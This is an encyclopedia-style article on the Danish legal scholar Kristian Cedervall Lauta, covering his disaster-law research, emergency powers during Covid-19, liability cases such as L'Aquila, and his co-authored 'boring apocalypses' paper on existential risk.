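# Kristian Cedervall Lauta: disaster law and existential risk

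## Lauta's career and the field of disaster research

Kristian Cedervall Lauta (born 1982) is a Danish legal scholar and professor at the University of Copenhagen. Since June 2022 he has also been its Prorector for Education, the member of top management responsible for teaching. He studies disaster law, the legal rules that apply before, during and after disasters. He also wrote a 2018 paper on "boring apocalypses" with Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas, applying ideas from disaster research to the study of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

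Researchers who study disasters such as earthquakes and floods have long asked why a society gave way as well as what struck it, and the same questions can be asked about humanity as a whole. Lauta was aware of the connection by 2017, when he referred readers of *Dysfunction and Disruption*, an essay on disaster risk and the law, to Martin Rees's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and to Bostrom's team at Oxford. He was a visiting scholar at the Cambridge centre that year. His University of Copenhagen staff profile, *Kristian Cedervall Lauta*, lists "Existential Risks and the Law" among the courses he has taught.

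Lauta also studies what governments may do in a crisis. His University of Copenhagen CV lists his main research topic as law and disasters, together with the state of emergency, a period in which a government suspends ordinary rules and rights because of an emergency. Lawyers also call this a state of exception.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers work with three basic terms: hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in a society, institution or structure that makes it more likely to fail under pressure, such as too little steel in the concrete of a block of flats. Exposure means the points at which the hazard can reach the vulnerability, as when people live in that block in an earthquake zone. A disaster requires all three. An earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster,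 and a badly built block may stand for generations in a country without earthquakes.

The causes of vulnerability to disasters go back further than poor building materials. In *Disaster research*, an article for Copenhagen Business School's newspaper, Lykkegaard (2017) reports an example Lauta gave from Italy, where an earthquake exposed corruption in the construction industry. Building firms could bribe authorities not to supervise their projects, which let them avoid building safety rules. A lawyer would find the bribery behind the poor concrete that an engineer would find in the rubble.

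Lauta's best-developed case, in *Katastrofer, ret og retfærdighed* ("Disasters, law and justice") (Lauta, 2020), compares two earthquakes of 2010. Lauta writes that the Haiti earthquake killed up to 200,000 people, flattened whole quarters of Port-au-Prince and set the country's economy back by years. Six weeks later, an earthquake some 500 times stronger hit Chile, but the losses were so much lower that the international press mostly overlooked it. Lauta attributes the difference entirely to how people organise their societies, build their houses and share out their resources, and not to nature or seismology.

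That goes a little too far. The factor of 500 describes the energy released at the source, and the Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital while the Chilean one began offshore. Some of the difference was therefore due to exposure, which seismology can help explain. But attributing part of the gap to exposure rather than vulnerability doesn't make the disaster natural, because people decide where a city grows and how its buildings are constructed.

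Few disaster researchers would now call any disaster purely natural. Lauta goes further, arguing that all disasters are man-made because they follow from decisions about where and how people live, who has access to knowledge and power, and who gets which resources. In the abstract of an earlier book chapter (Lauta 2018, in *Disasters and Responsibility*), he calls the modern disaster "anything but natural in its constitution". An obvious counterexample would be a hazard so large that no building code would matter. Researchers can mostly ignore this possibility when they study floods and earthquakes, but it is harder to ignore when they study extinction.

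In the 2020 essay, Lauta explains why disasters should concern lawyers by drawing on the political philosopher Judith Shklar, who wrote that people see the bad things that happen to them as either misfortune or injustice. Which they see depends on their politics and on what they know about the world. For centuries people may have seen disasters as misfortunes. As they learn more about the causes, they increasingly see injustices, and people who believe they have suffered an injustice look for someone to hold responsible.

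His example is Pio Albergo Trivulzio, a large nursing home in Milan where an estimated 435 residents died between January and April 2020. Alessandro Azzoni, whose mother was among them, set up a truth and justice commission with other bereaved relatives. They blame her death on a lack of care and knowledge, and perhaps on harmful acts such as discharging untested hospital patients into the home, rather than on the virus. In the terms above, the virus was the hazard, the home's poor care was a vulnerability, and the untested patients created the exposure. A court can do little about the virus, but it can ask who was responsible for the poor care and the exposure.

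### Education and posts

Lauta has spent nearly all of his career at the University of Copenhagen. His CV gives an LL.B. in 2005, an LL.M. in 2008 and a PhD in 2012, with a stay in 2009 as visiting scholar at the Center for Law, Energy & the Environment at the University of California, Berkeley. (The student and staff newspaper, in University Post's *New prorector wants more UCPH T-Shirts*, has him completing the doctorate in 2011. The gap may only be the one between finishing a thesis and receiving the degree.)

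He became assistant professor in 2013 and published his book *Disaster Law* the following year. In 2016 he became associate professor at the Faculty of Law's Center for International Law, Conflict and Crisis and senior editor for disaster law at the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. He visited Cambridge in 2017 and, that same year, joined the Young Academy of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, where he remained a member until 2022. In 2019 the Faculty of Law made him professor and associate dean for education, the post he held until he became prorector.

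### The Copenhagen Center for Disaster Research

Lauta did much of his research in these years through the Copenhagen Center for Disaster Research (COPE), which had several founders. According to the university's announcement, reposted by Innovation Toronto, the University of Copenhagen and Copenhagen Business School developed the centre together, with Peter Kjær Mackie Jensen as its first head. Lykkegaard calls Morten Thanning Vendelø, a business-school professor who studies crowd safety and crisis management, one of the founders. The publisher's page for a book by Dahlberg, Rubin and Vendelø lists Rasmus Dahlberg and Vendelø as co-founders, and Routledge's biography of Lauta calls him a founding member. According to COPE, the founders came from all six of the university's faculties.

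COPE held its first event on 21 December 2012, the day the world was supposed to end according to the old Mayan calendar, and participants went home with packets of emergency food. The centre was founded in response to the relief effort after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, when many aid organisations arrived and often worked chaotically, with little coordination or knowledge of the communities they had come to help. The founders planned a "Disaster Situation Room" where researchers and relief workers would sit together and give advice during a disaster. They also hoped to influence the press. Jensen recalled in New Atlas' *University of Copenhagen opens Center for Disaster Research* that after the Haiti earthquake, money went mainly into digging survivors out of the rubble, which made for dramatic television, while people were dying in the streets.

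By October 2017 Lauta was chairing the centre. He told Lykkegaard that it made "so little sense" to study disasters from one point of view, because anyone who wants to write about human rights after an earthquake has to know something about how earthquakes work. COPE now lists Emmanuel Raju as its director.

### Three research projects

Changing Disasters was the largest project Lauta helped lead. He drafted the application and served as deputy principal investigator under Professor Morten Broberg. The university provided DKK 17.9 million from its own funds. The researchers studied how societies shape disasters and how disasters then change societies. PreventionWeb describes three interdisciplinary clusters of work. "Imaginations" dealt with how people interpret disasters, "Interventions" with how they respond, and "Transformations" with the technical, institutional and social changes that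 follow.

The grant came in January 2013, when, according to the University of Copenhagen's *UCPH Excellence Programme for Interdisciplinary Research*, 18 projects won grants from a pot of nearly half a billion kroner. Lauta's CV dates the grant to 2012, which is most likely the year of the application. His publisher's biography refers to the university's "2016 programme", a nickname that probably comes from *2016*, the four-year strategy that the University of Copenhagen (2012) issued in June 2012. The programme's evaluators still wrote of the "UCPH 2016 Funds". Broberg and Lauta opened the project on 1 November 2013, and it ran until 2017.

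IRDR (2015), an international research programme on disaster risk, reported that Changing Disasters convened the first Northern European conference on emergency and disaster studies in December 2015. The project later hosted a second at the Faculty of Law. Lauta also wrote *Dysfunction and Disruption* as part of the project. When Lykkegaard interviewed him, he and 12 colleagues were finishing their work, and he said they had noticed that lawmakers respond to each disaster by passing a law that matches it. Lauta called this "meaningless", since the next hurricane will come from another direction and with another strength. He also said that "we need a disaster before changes are made". Together, the remarks describe a society that acts too late and too narrowly, but he gave no count of laws in the interview to show how common this pattern is.

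In *Mid-term evaluation of The UCPH Excellence Programme for Interdisciplinary Research*, an outside panel (Bock, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) praised the programme warmly but gave only one of its 18 projects the top mark, "world-leading excellence". The panel also found that many projects had brought in the humanities and social sciences too late to help frame the questions. This was less of a concern for Changing Disasters, which lawyers had led from the start.

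**NORDRESS**, a Nordic Centre of Excellence on resilience to natural hazards, was a much broader project in which Lauta had a smaller part. He co-wrote the application and took part in the research. His CV lists the grant as NOK 23 million from the Nordic research funder NordForsk in 2014. The researchers studied resilience at the level of individuals, communities, infrastructure and institutions.

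Some of the clearest results, none of them from Lauta's own research, concern individuals. NORDRESS's *Annual reporting 2019-2020* (2021) describes a study of Swedish adults who survived the 2004 tsunami. In the first year, their rate of stress-related disorders was far higher than that of a matched comparison group. It then fell, and from the fifth year on the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a study of Icelanders who survived avalanches as children, a lack of social support during and after the event was one predictor of disturbed sleep 16 years later. In the field's terms, the avalanche was the hazard and the lack of support was a vulnerability, because part of the lasting harm depended on who was there to help.

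The community researchers' work was more practical. They ran workshops on emergency response and long-term recovery with every municipality in South Iceland, and helped set up information centres after an avalanche and a landslide in 2020. NORDRESS was due to end in 2019 but received an extra year. NordForsk's *Confirmation of project conclusion* (2021) records the approval of its final report.

**ESPREssO** (Enhancing Synergies for Disaster Prevention in the European Union) began in 2016 with money from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. Lauta led one of its work packages and was a co-principal investigator. His CV lists "€295,000 (€3 million)", presumably Copenhagen's share and the total budget. COPE's *ESPREssO EU Project* describes three problems the partners took on. Officials who prepare for disasters often work separately from those who adapt to climate change. Scientific knowledge doesn't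 reach law and policy as it should. National rules are poorly suited to crises that cross borders.

The partners compared law, policy and science in six European countries, including Denmark. They built a role-playing exercise for crisis managers and a database of measures, from which they drew 68 possible solutions and 30 examples of good practice. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the two main products were a set of guidelines for managing risk and a "Vision Paper" on what Europe should research next. The partners handed out about 300 copies of these at a European forum in Rome in November 2018. CORDIS describes what the partners produced and hoped for, but does not record any government changing its rules as a result. The Danish national report is the most downloaded item on Lauta's university profile, with 1,146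 downloads.

### The 2021 book and the prorectorship

In 2021 Lauta published a book in Danish, *Katastrofer – og hvad de kan lære os om os selv* ("Disasters – and what they can teach us about ourselves"). The university describes it as a book about how people react to disasters, as individuals and as societies. Its main idea, reflected in the title, is that disasters reveal things about a society that ordinary life hides.

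Lauta also spelled out that idea in a January 2023 University of Copenhagen profile, *Kristian Cedervall Lauta*, where he says that how a society handles a crisis decides whether the consequences become catastrophic. He names corruption, trust in the authorities, education, the economy and social capital as reasons disasters hit countries differently. In his view, Denmark starts from a good position but does not always learn from its mistakes, for instance in how sweeping its crisis laws are and how far it sets aside normal democratic procedure.

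Lauta is more optimistic about individuals. He told University Post in 2022 that research shows people "first and foremost want to help each other" when disaster strikes, although some expect everyone to fight for themselves. He had seen this willingness to help during the pandemic and again after the invasion of Ukraine.

The University of Copenhagen announced in *New prorector* (2022) that Lauta would become Prorector for Education on 15 June, after a unanimous recommendation from the nomination committee, and would begin with a new education strategy. He wanted the university to have the solidarity he had seen among neighbours in a disaster, and asked people to judge him by how many graduates wore a University of Copenhagen T-shirt to their old school's reunion. He admitted to University Post that this could seem weird, but reasoned that students who feel they belong cope better when their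 studies get hard and cross more easily between faculties.

The comparison is appealing but limited, because the research Lauta cites is about emergencies, and a university with four campuses and 36 departments is not usually in one. He seemed aware that he could not create a shared identity by order. He said that decisions had to come from below, and that in education the local boards of studies already held nearly all the power. His CV lists him as prorector from 2022, with no end date, and he does not teach while he holds the post.

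## Disaster law: emergency powers, responsibility and rights

Routledge published Lauta's *Disaster Law* in 2014, with 2015 on the title page. Lauta wanted a theory to hold together the rules that apply before, during and after disasters, and he built it around what happens to emergency powers once people stop believing that disasters are natural. The argument runs in four steps:

1. People once saw disasters as acts of God or of nature, and now see them largely as the result of social choices.
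2. Governments had justified emergency powers by pointing to a shock from outside society.
3. If much of the trouble comes from inside society, the line between normal times and emergency weakens.
4. Ordinary law therefore governs more of the prevention, the response and the aftermath.

Lauta traces the history behind the change of view in *Disasters and Responsibility*. Before the Enlightenment, Europeans saw disasters as God's will. They argued over why God had chosen a particular town or particular victims, mostly in religious communities and seldom in court. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, educated Europeans looked for natural causes instead, and Immanuel Kant wrote a series of essays on what caused the quake. Lawyers classed such events as *force majeure*, meaning something beyond human control that excuses people from their obligations. Over the past few decades, researchers have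 turned to vulnerability to explain disasters. Hopkins (2017), reviewing the book in the *Canterbury Law Review*, highlighted its example of a disaster in the Chilean desert caused by 0.2 mm of rain, about as much as falls in two hours on an average Danish winter's day.

Lauta concedes in *New Fault Lines?* (2014), an article on responsibility for disasters, that this history is rough. Jean-Jacques Rousseau was already blaming the people of Lisbon for living close together in tall buildings. Lauta replies that this view was not common at the time among researchers or the populations hit by disasters.

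Lauta argues that lawyers traditionally drew a sharp line between normal times and emergencies, and that in an emergency rulers could set aside norms, democracy and rights on grounds of necessity. The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave the best-known version of this idea in the 1920s, arguing that whoever decides that an exception exists is the true sovereign and that no law can settle that decision in advance. Lauta rejects this and treats disaster management as a normal part of the legal system. Hopkins saw this as relevant to New Zealand, where parliament passed the Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Act after the earthquakes there. He thought the Act put only "a thin veneer of legality" over the old exceptionalism.

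The argument is weakest where it moves from the causes of disasters to emergency powers. A government may have to act within hours whatever caused the emergency. But because disasters have social causes, people can foresee many of them, so a legislature can write the rules beforehand. This is compatible, despite appearances, with Lauta's view that disasters remain unforeseeable and legal systems must plan for that, which Hopkins places at the heart of the book. Danish politicians could not have foreseen Covid-19 in particular, but they knew that epidemics happen, and they had an Epidemic Act.

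### Emergency powers in the pandemic

Denmark's constitution has no general clause on states of emergency, as Nyborg, Klinge and colleagues explain in *Covid-19 and Emergency laws in Denmark* (2020). Danish lawyers recognise an unwritten principle of constitutional necessity, but the government did not invoke it in 2020. Parliament amended the Epidemic Act instead. Until then, according to an analysis from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2020), each of Denmark's five regions had an epidemic commission, chaired by a police director, whose members included a physician, a veterinarian and three regional politicians. The commissions could forcibly isolate and treat people, cordon off areas and ban certain large events. The main change was that the amendment moved all these powers to the Health Minister and added new ones.

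Sweden also stayed within ordinary law. Cameron (2021), in *COVID-19 in Sweden*, explains that the constitution has no peacetime state of emergency, but statutes contain special provisions that the authorities can activate in a crisis. According to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, many other states also relied on existing health legislation, some of it decades old and poorly suited to the purpose.

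All this roughly fits Lauta's argument. But Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *The State of Emergency Virus*, report that more governments than ever before declared a state of emergency during the pandemic, so the state of exception had not faded away. The Nordic examples may reflect Nordic constitutions more than a general change in how people think about disasters.

When the line between normal times and emergency weakens, ordinary law can restrain emergency powers or absorb them. The Danish case can also be read, less comfortably, as an example of absorption. The Local's *Think tank calls on Danish parliament to seize back Covid powers* (2020) reports that in June 2020 a Danish think tank urged parliament to start taking its powers back. The think tank accepted the March measures as justified but thought politicians should have begun to reverse them once the outbreak was under control. It described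 Danish political life as still in a "state of emergency", although nobody had formally declared one.

Lauta shared some of this concern. He and Jens Elo Rytter, another Danish legal scholar, sat on a Corona Task Force set up by Djøf, a Danish union whose members include lawyers and economists. Djøf said it formed the group because emergency powers might turn into normal ones. In the group's first brief, Friis, Lauta and colleagues (2020) compared how European countries had handled lockdowns and freedom of assembly.

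In his own first assessment, *Something is Forgotten in the State of Denmark*, published in May 2020, Lauta (2020) explained much of the Danish reaction by the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from technology management. A danger is easy to control early on, but people then know too little about it to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive. He found that the government's approach had so far succeeded in limiting the spread, and he saw nothing blatantly unconstitutional in it, but he worried that Denmark had forgotten about the resilience of its own society.

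By March 2021, Lauta could draw on an expert report that mostly praised the Danish response, including its balance between the rule of law and the need for speed. In *The Eternal Emergency?*, on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog, he agreed that the crisis had shown a "robust constitutional state" but listed weaknesses, including centralisation and the division of powers. His criticism fits the history of the epidemic commissions, because Denmark stayed within ordinary law but shifted power under that law to one minister.

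The pandemic supports Lauta's claim that ordinary law now governs more of what happens in emergencies, at least in some countries. It gives much less support to the hope that ordinary law will restrain governments, because a formal state of emergency usually has conditions and an end date, and an amended health act need not have either.

### Who is to blame?

If people cause disasters, some of them may be answerable for the harm. Lauta's *New Fault Lines?* develops this idea using Judith Shklar's distinction between misfortune and injustice, and applies it to a famous recent disaster trial.

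In April 2009 an earthquake destroyed much of the Italian town of L'Aquila and killed 309 people. A week earlier, members of a national risk commission had met there and publicly reassured the residents. Some of the bereaved said the reassurance had persuaded their relatives to stay indoors. In 2012 a tribunal sentenced six scientists and one public official to six years in prison for manslaughter. More than 5,000 scientists signed a petition in protest, and newspapers compared the case to Galileo's.

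In *The L'Aquila Seven*, Alemanno and Lauta (2014) thought the newspapers had misread the case as a prosecution for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutors accused the seven of keeping quiet about a small remaining risk that they knew of, and of underestimating it when, as Italy's leading seismologists, they should have known better. On this reading, the court punished professional neglect and bad risk communication.

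In November 2014 a court acquitted the six scientists on appeal and convicted only the official, with a shorter sentence. L'Aquila is therefore a poor example of courts holding scientists responsible, but still a good example of bereaved families looking for someone to hold responsible. Lauta retells the case at length four years later in *Disasters and Responsibility* without mentioning the acquittals. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, a later study of the trial documents, found that the proceedings had exposed inadequate disaster governance, which the acquittals don't disprove.

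Lauta argued in 2014 that the judgment was part of a continuing development. He pointed to Chile, where prosecutors charged officials with manslaughter over the lack of a tsunami alarm in 2010, and to the more than one million legal claims after Hurricane Katrina. He also cited the Mont Blanc tunnel fire and BP's guilty plea over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, though these are industrial accidents, for which people have long expected someone to be held responsible. The examples show that such cases arise in many countries, but not how much more common they have become. *Law and disasters*, a study of Slovenian case law, reaches a similar conclusion about the growing use of criminal law, but its wording is so close to Lauta's that it may reflect his influence as much as independent agreement.

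In *Disasters and Responsibility*, Lauta says these cases share serious losses, complicated causes and "tricky distinctions". He doesn't think the losses or the causes make them especially difficult, since judges deal with both in murder trials and custody disputes. He also rejects the idea that blame shared by many should fall on no one. Before Katrina, US Army engineers neglected the levees, officials let emergency plans go out of date and some residents ignored the order to leave, but none of these failures excuses the others.

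He worries more about the distinctions a judge may have to draw between nature and culture, between negligence and a political priority, and between scientific misconduct and honest uncertainty. Politicians, scientists and philosophers have not settled these matters, but a judge still has to rule for one side or the other.

The hundreds of deaths at the Pio Albergo Trivulzio nursing home in Milan show all three features. Italian prosecutors opened a large investigation into Trivulzio and several other homes. To convict anyone, they would have to connect particular deaths to particular failures, even though the virus was killing old people all over northern Italy at the time. A court would also have to draw one of Lauta's tricky distinctions. Sending untested hospital patients into a nursing home looks reckless, but a defendant could answer that the hospitals needed the beds and that somebody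 had to choose between two dangers. Lauta wrote while the investigation was under way, so the case shows that relatives and prosecutors were looking for a culprit but doesn't establish that anyone was guilty.

Lauta was sure that more Covid-19 cases would follow, and alluded to one that Danish readers would recognize. In November 2020, the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink, including healthy animals, without the legal authority to do so.

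In the same essay, he describes how the search for responsibility has extended from vulnerability to the hazard itself. Almost 1,000 climate cases were under way around the world at the time. In one, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE over a melting glacier above his home town, asking it to pay 0.5% of the cost, in line with its share of emissions. When a flood has human causes, people can also dispute who is responsible for the hazard, the last part of a disaster that lawyers could once attribute to nature.

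Lauta cites several critics of blame. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, contrasts a "blame culture" with a "just culture" and regards blame as a false quick fix. The legal theorist Linda Ross Meyer describes lawyers as colonising catastrophe. Shklar herself doubted that law could keep up with people's changing sense of what counts as unjust. Alemanno and Lauta worry that if only experts answer for disasters, everyone else may stop using their own judgement. In their view, the people of L'Aquila had come to depend entirely on scientific advice. Fear of prison may also lead scientists to warn about everything or say nothing.

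### Natural hazards and the right to life

Victims can also bring a claim against the state for failing to protect their rights. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as both banning unlawful killing and requiring states to protect people from known dangers.

The Court developed this duty in an industrial case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed people living in the slum beside it. It extended the duty to a natural hazard in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). The town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus lay in the path of mudslides, and the authorities had taken none of the protective measures proposed to them. According to Forced Migration Review, a first flow of mud reached the town in July 2000 without hurting anyone. Officials ordered an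 evacuation but did not stop people going home the next day, when the mud had gone down, and the main slide then killed at least eight. Russian courts refused compensation, holding that the deaths were natural and that nobody could have foreseen or prevented them.

The Strasbourg judges disagreed and held unanimously that Russia had violated Article 2 by failing to protect Vladimir Budayev, who died, and the other residents, as Housing Rights Watch's *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* records. From the two judgments, Haenni Dale and Kälin (2008) conclude in *Disaster Risk Mitigation* that a state violates the right to life if it neglects feasible measures against a foreseeable disaster. A state must have working safety rules, warn people and evacuate them in time. It must also investigate the deaths afterwards, although in some cases of negligence a civil or disciplinary remedy can be enough,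 without a criminal trial.

The judges still distinguished between the two kinds of hazard, giving states an especially wide "margin of appreciation" (the freedom the Court leaves to national authorities) where the hazard is natural. Lauta and Rytter (2016), in *A landslide on a mudslide?*, used disaster research to question this distinction and proposed an "all hazards" approach to Article 2. Tyrnauz is a good example for their argument because the mud came off a mountain, but officials had left the town unprotected and let the evacuees return.

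The Court has some reason for caution, because governments have less control over natural hazards than over factories. But the duty already extends only to feasible measures, so judges can take into account how little a state could have done without applying a looser standard to every natural hazard from the start.

Other lawyers have been slower to adopt the social view of disasters. The UN's International Law Commission finished draft articles on protecting people in disasters in 2016, but O'Donnell (2019) found in *Vulnerability and the International Law Commission's Draft Articles* that they fell back on a conservative understanding of vulnerability. The European Court of Human Rights has also not always relied on the right to life (Article 2). Wadud (2024) explains in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* that in the Swiss climate case of 2024 the court decided the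 association's complaint under Article 8, on private and family life, and left Article 2 aside.

Lauta updated a 2016 handbook chapter as *Rights and disasters* (2024). The original title played on the supposed contrast between human rights and "natural" disasters. He dropped "natural" because people now accept that disasters aren't natural. He also dropped "human", suggesting that rights are "no longer human either", probably because some countries have granted legal rights to rivers and other parts of nature. The new version also sets out research questions for rights lawyers who work on disasters.

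### The reviews, and who founded the field

Hopkins reviewed *Disaster Law* warmly in January 2017, writing that lawyers had mostly produced practical studies and that Lauta had now given them the theory they lacked. He found the chapter on responsibility slightly disconnected from the rest, since the book turns there from public law and emergency powers to liability. He also wanted the conclusion to say more clearly which approach to disaster law Lauta favoured. The criticism of the responsibility chapter is fair as a comment on structure, but Lauta's later articles and 2018 chapter show why he included the subject. He thinks one change in how people see disasters explains developments in both emergency powers and liability.

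Karen Da Costa of University College London had reviewed the book a year earlier, referring readers to Emmanuele Sommario's work on derogation, the procedure by which a state suspends some of its duties under a human rights treaty (Da Costa 2016). Derogation is awkward for Lauta's thesis because the European Convention, which he and Rytter wanted to apply to all hazards, still allows it in a public emergency. The treaty therefore keeps the old distinction between normal times and emergency.

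Lauta entered a field that others had founded. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004, when Lauta was still a student. *Disaster Law and Policy*, a textbook by Daniel Farber and his co-authors, was in its second edition by 2010, the year Farber and Michael Faure edited a collection called *Disaster Law*. Robert Verchick was writing about "disaster justice" by 2012. Lauta cites all of them in *Dysfunction and Disruption*.

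Lauta was not the first to bring theory to the subject either, so Hopkins's praise is somewhat overstated. Sterett (2013), in *Disaster and Sociolegal Studies*, had already surveyed the "juridification of disaster", the process by which disasters become matters for law. Nitrato Izzo (2013), in *Law, State and the Politics of Catastrophes*, linked catastrophes to injustice and complained that legal scholars had long disregarded them. Sheila Jasanoff, reviewing the 2013 volume that Sterett edited, wrote that its contributors all agreed that the boundary between nature and culture makes little sense in the study of disasters. Lauta's contribution was to combine emergency powers and liability in one book-length argument. He drew on EU and Nordic examples for disaster management, and on case law and legislation from several countries, particularly the United States, for liability.

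## Boring apocalypses: hazard, vulnerability and exposure in existential risk

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) presented *Governing Boring Apocalypses* at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016 and published it in a special issue of *Futures* in 2018. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted it in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024). *Governing Boring Apocalypses* uses "boring apocalypse" to mean a slow or indirect route to an existential outcome, through ordinary weaknesses rather than one spectacular event.

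### Bostrom's definition and the neglected routes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines existential risk to include a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. A small population that survived for a million years without ever rebuilding would also have lost most of what humanity could have become.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) placed existential risks in one corner of a grid of severity and scope. The harm must be at least "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life, and must affect all or almost all future generations. The two world wars don't qualify, because humanity recovered from them. Bostrom also specified that extinction must be premature to count. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that this is because humanity will die out eventually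 whatever it does, so only an early end is a catastrophe.

Liu and colleagues largely accept the definition. They object that the grid sorts risks by severity and scope but not by source, so it doesn't help distinguish between routes to the X box. They think researchers have mostly studied single events that would wipe out humanity directly and fairly quickly, such as a nuclear war. Defences against those events would block only some of these routes.

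Bostrom had not ignored the slower routes. In 2002 he sorted existential risks into four groups, of which only the "bangs" are sudden. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop much further, perhaps because they have already used up the coal, oil and ores that they would need to rebuild. He also warned of a "Good-story bias", which makes people neglect scenarios too dull for a film. (His example of a dull scenario was sudden extinction without warning, so for him "boring" meant an end without a plot.)

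But he thought crunches much less likely than bangs. He also classed threats to biodiversity, moderate global warming and worldwide recessions as risks that humanity can endure. The main difference between the two papers is that Liu and colleagues think problems of this size, which hardly anyone would call existential individually, could interact until humanity could not recover.

Their central claim is that an existential hazard is sufficient but not necessary for an existential outcome. Such a hazard would bring about the outcome by itself, but an ordinary hazard could do the same if it struck a society that was weak enough. If they are right, a perfect defence against every existential hazard would still leave some existential risk. They do not claim that a society can collapse without any hazard, or that researchers have been looking in the wrong places.

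### The formula

The authors express the idea with a formula from disaster research:

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

In ordinary disaster work, people can estimate hazard, vulnerability and exposure and multiply them to calculate risk. GFDRR's *Impact and risk*, a guide from a disaster-risk facility at the World Bank, does this for particular places. But there is no record of past human extinctions to work from. Liu and colleagues use the same product for existential risk, and say in a note that it is "not a mathematically valid equation" and only expresses how the variables are related.

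They then move the word "existential" around on the right-hand side:

- **Existential Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure.** This covers hazards so large that the other two factors hardly matter. The authors' example is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. No building code or well-run ministry would help, so people could only deal with the hazard itself.
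- **Hazard × Existential Vulnerability × Exposure.** Here the hazard is ordinary, but society is so fragile that it fails anyway.
- **Hazard × Vulnerability × Existential Exposure.** The hazard is again ordinary, but it reaches so much at once that the damage spreads everywhere. The authors classify the internet and global energy markets as exposures of roughly this kind, because the whole world has come to depend on them.

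The first version fits awkwardly with the multiplication. If an existential hazard is sufficient, vulnerability and exposure must both equal 1 when it occurs, so the product is just the probability of the hazard. The new idea is in the other two versions.

An example with invented numbers, all far too high to be realistic, shows how the factors combine. Suppose the chance that someone engineers a devastating crop disease this century is 0.1. The chance that it then reaches the crops most people live on is 0.4, and the chance that food supplies and governments fail beyond recovery once it does is 0.5. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%.

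Better laboratory security now halves the hazard, and the risk falls to 0.01. Governments conclude that the problem is solved and let their food reserves run down. If this doubles the vulnerability, the risk returns to its original level, 0.05 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.02. Liu and colleagues call this kind of safety "symbolic". They warn that work on existential hazards could even leave humanity more fragile.

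That is possible, but it takes a lot of complacency. In the example, vulnerability has to rise from 0.5 to 1, which means certain failure, just to cancel the gain. If it rose to 0.7, the risk would be 0.014, still well below 0.02. Reducing the hazard raises the overall risk only if vulnerability grows by a larger factor than the hazard shrinks, and the authors give no evidence of how often this happens.

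The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) includes among the uncertainties of flood risk the effect of better protection, which encourages building on the flood plain and so increases the damage. In the terms used here, flood defences increase exposure.

A better argument for working on vulnerability, and one that doesn't require complacency, is that it can reduce the risk from several hazards at once. Suppose a second hazard, such as a volcanic winter, is as likely as the crop disease and would strike the same weak food system. The total risk is then about 4%. Halving the likelihood of one hazard reduces it to about 3%, while halving the shared vulnerability reduces it to about 2%. This advantage grows with the number of hazards, including ones nobody has thought of. It disappears if vulnerability is much harder to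 reduce, and the formula doesn't show whether it is.

### Four kinds of vulnerability and exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" sorts vulnerabilities into four kinds and exposures into four parallel kinds. Three of the kinds of vulnerability correspond to ideas lawyers use to decide who is responsible for harm.

| Category | Source of the vulnerability | Legal counterpart | Source of the exposure |
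|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Existing as a human being in this universe | None | Living on Earth |
| Passive | Failing to act | Omission | Indirect effects of arrangements meant for something else |
| Active | Acting too little or in the wrong way | Negligence | Direct effects of arrangements meant for something else |
| Intentional | Keeping a weakness on purpose | Intention | Arrangements that impose the exposure on purpose |

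Passive and active vulnerabilities can each be built, institutional or cultural. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure, institutional ones come from poor governance, and cultural ones come from the public's habits and beliefs. For example, the ridicule that keeps extinction out of serious politics is a passive cultural vulnerability, and greetings that spread disease are an active one. The paper divides both indirect and direct exposure by whether the damage would fall on society or on the natural environment that supports it.

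A single danger can involve several categories. In an asteroid strike, the asteroid is the hazard, and living on a planet that asteroids hit is an ontological exposure. The human body's almost continuous need for food is an ontological vulnerability if dust blocks out the sun for years. The authors list the lack of an asteroid defence programme as a passive, built vulnerability, since in their account the technology existed but nobody had deployed it.

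This last classification is doubtful. Bostrom describes such a defence as a rocket with a nuclear bomb that would push the asteroid off course. That would be mitigation, because it deals with the hazard before it arrives. If a lack of mitigation counts as a vulnerability, so does every preventable hazard, and the paper's central distinction becomes less clear. A better example is the lack of public investment in alternative foods for a volcanic winter, which the paper lists as a passive, institutional vulnerability. Such foods would not stop an eruption or an asteroid, but they would help more people survive the aftermath.

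**Staple-crop monocultures** are an active vulnerability. Competition pushes farmers everywhere towards the same few high-yielding crops, so a disease that can kill one field can kill most of them. The authors list this as a built vulnerability and also as a cultural one, because diets around the world have become so alike that only monocultures can meet the demand. It is probably the best illustration of what they mean by "boring", since nobody involved does anything outrageous.

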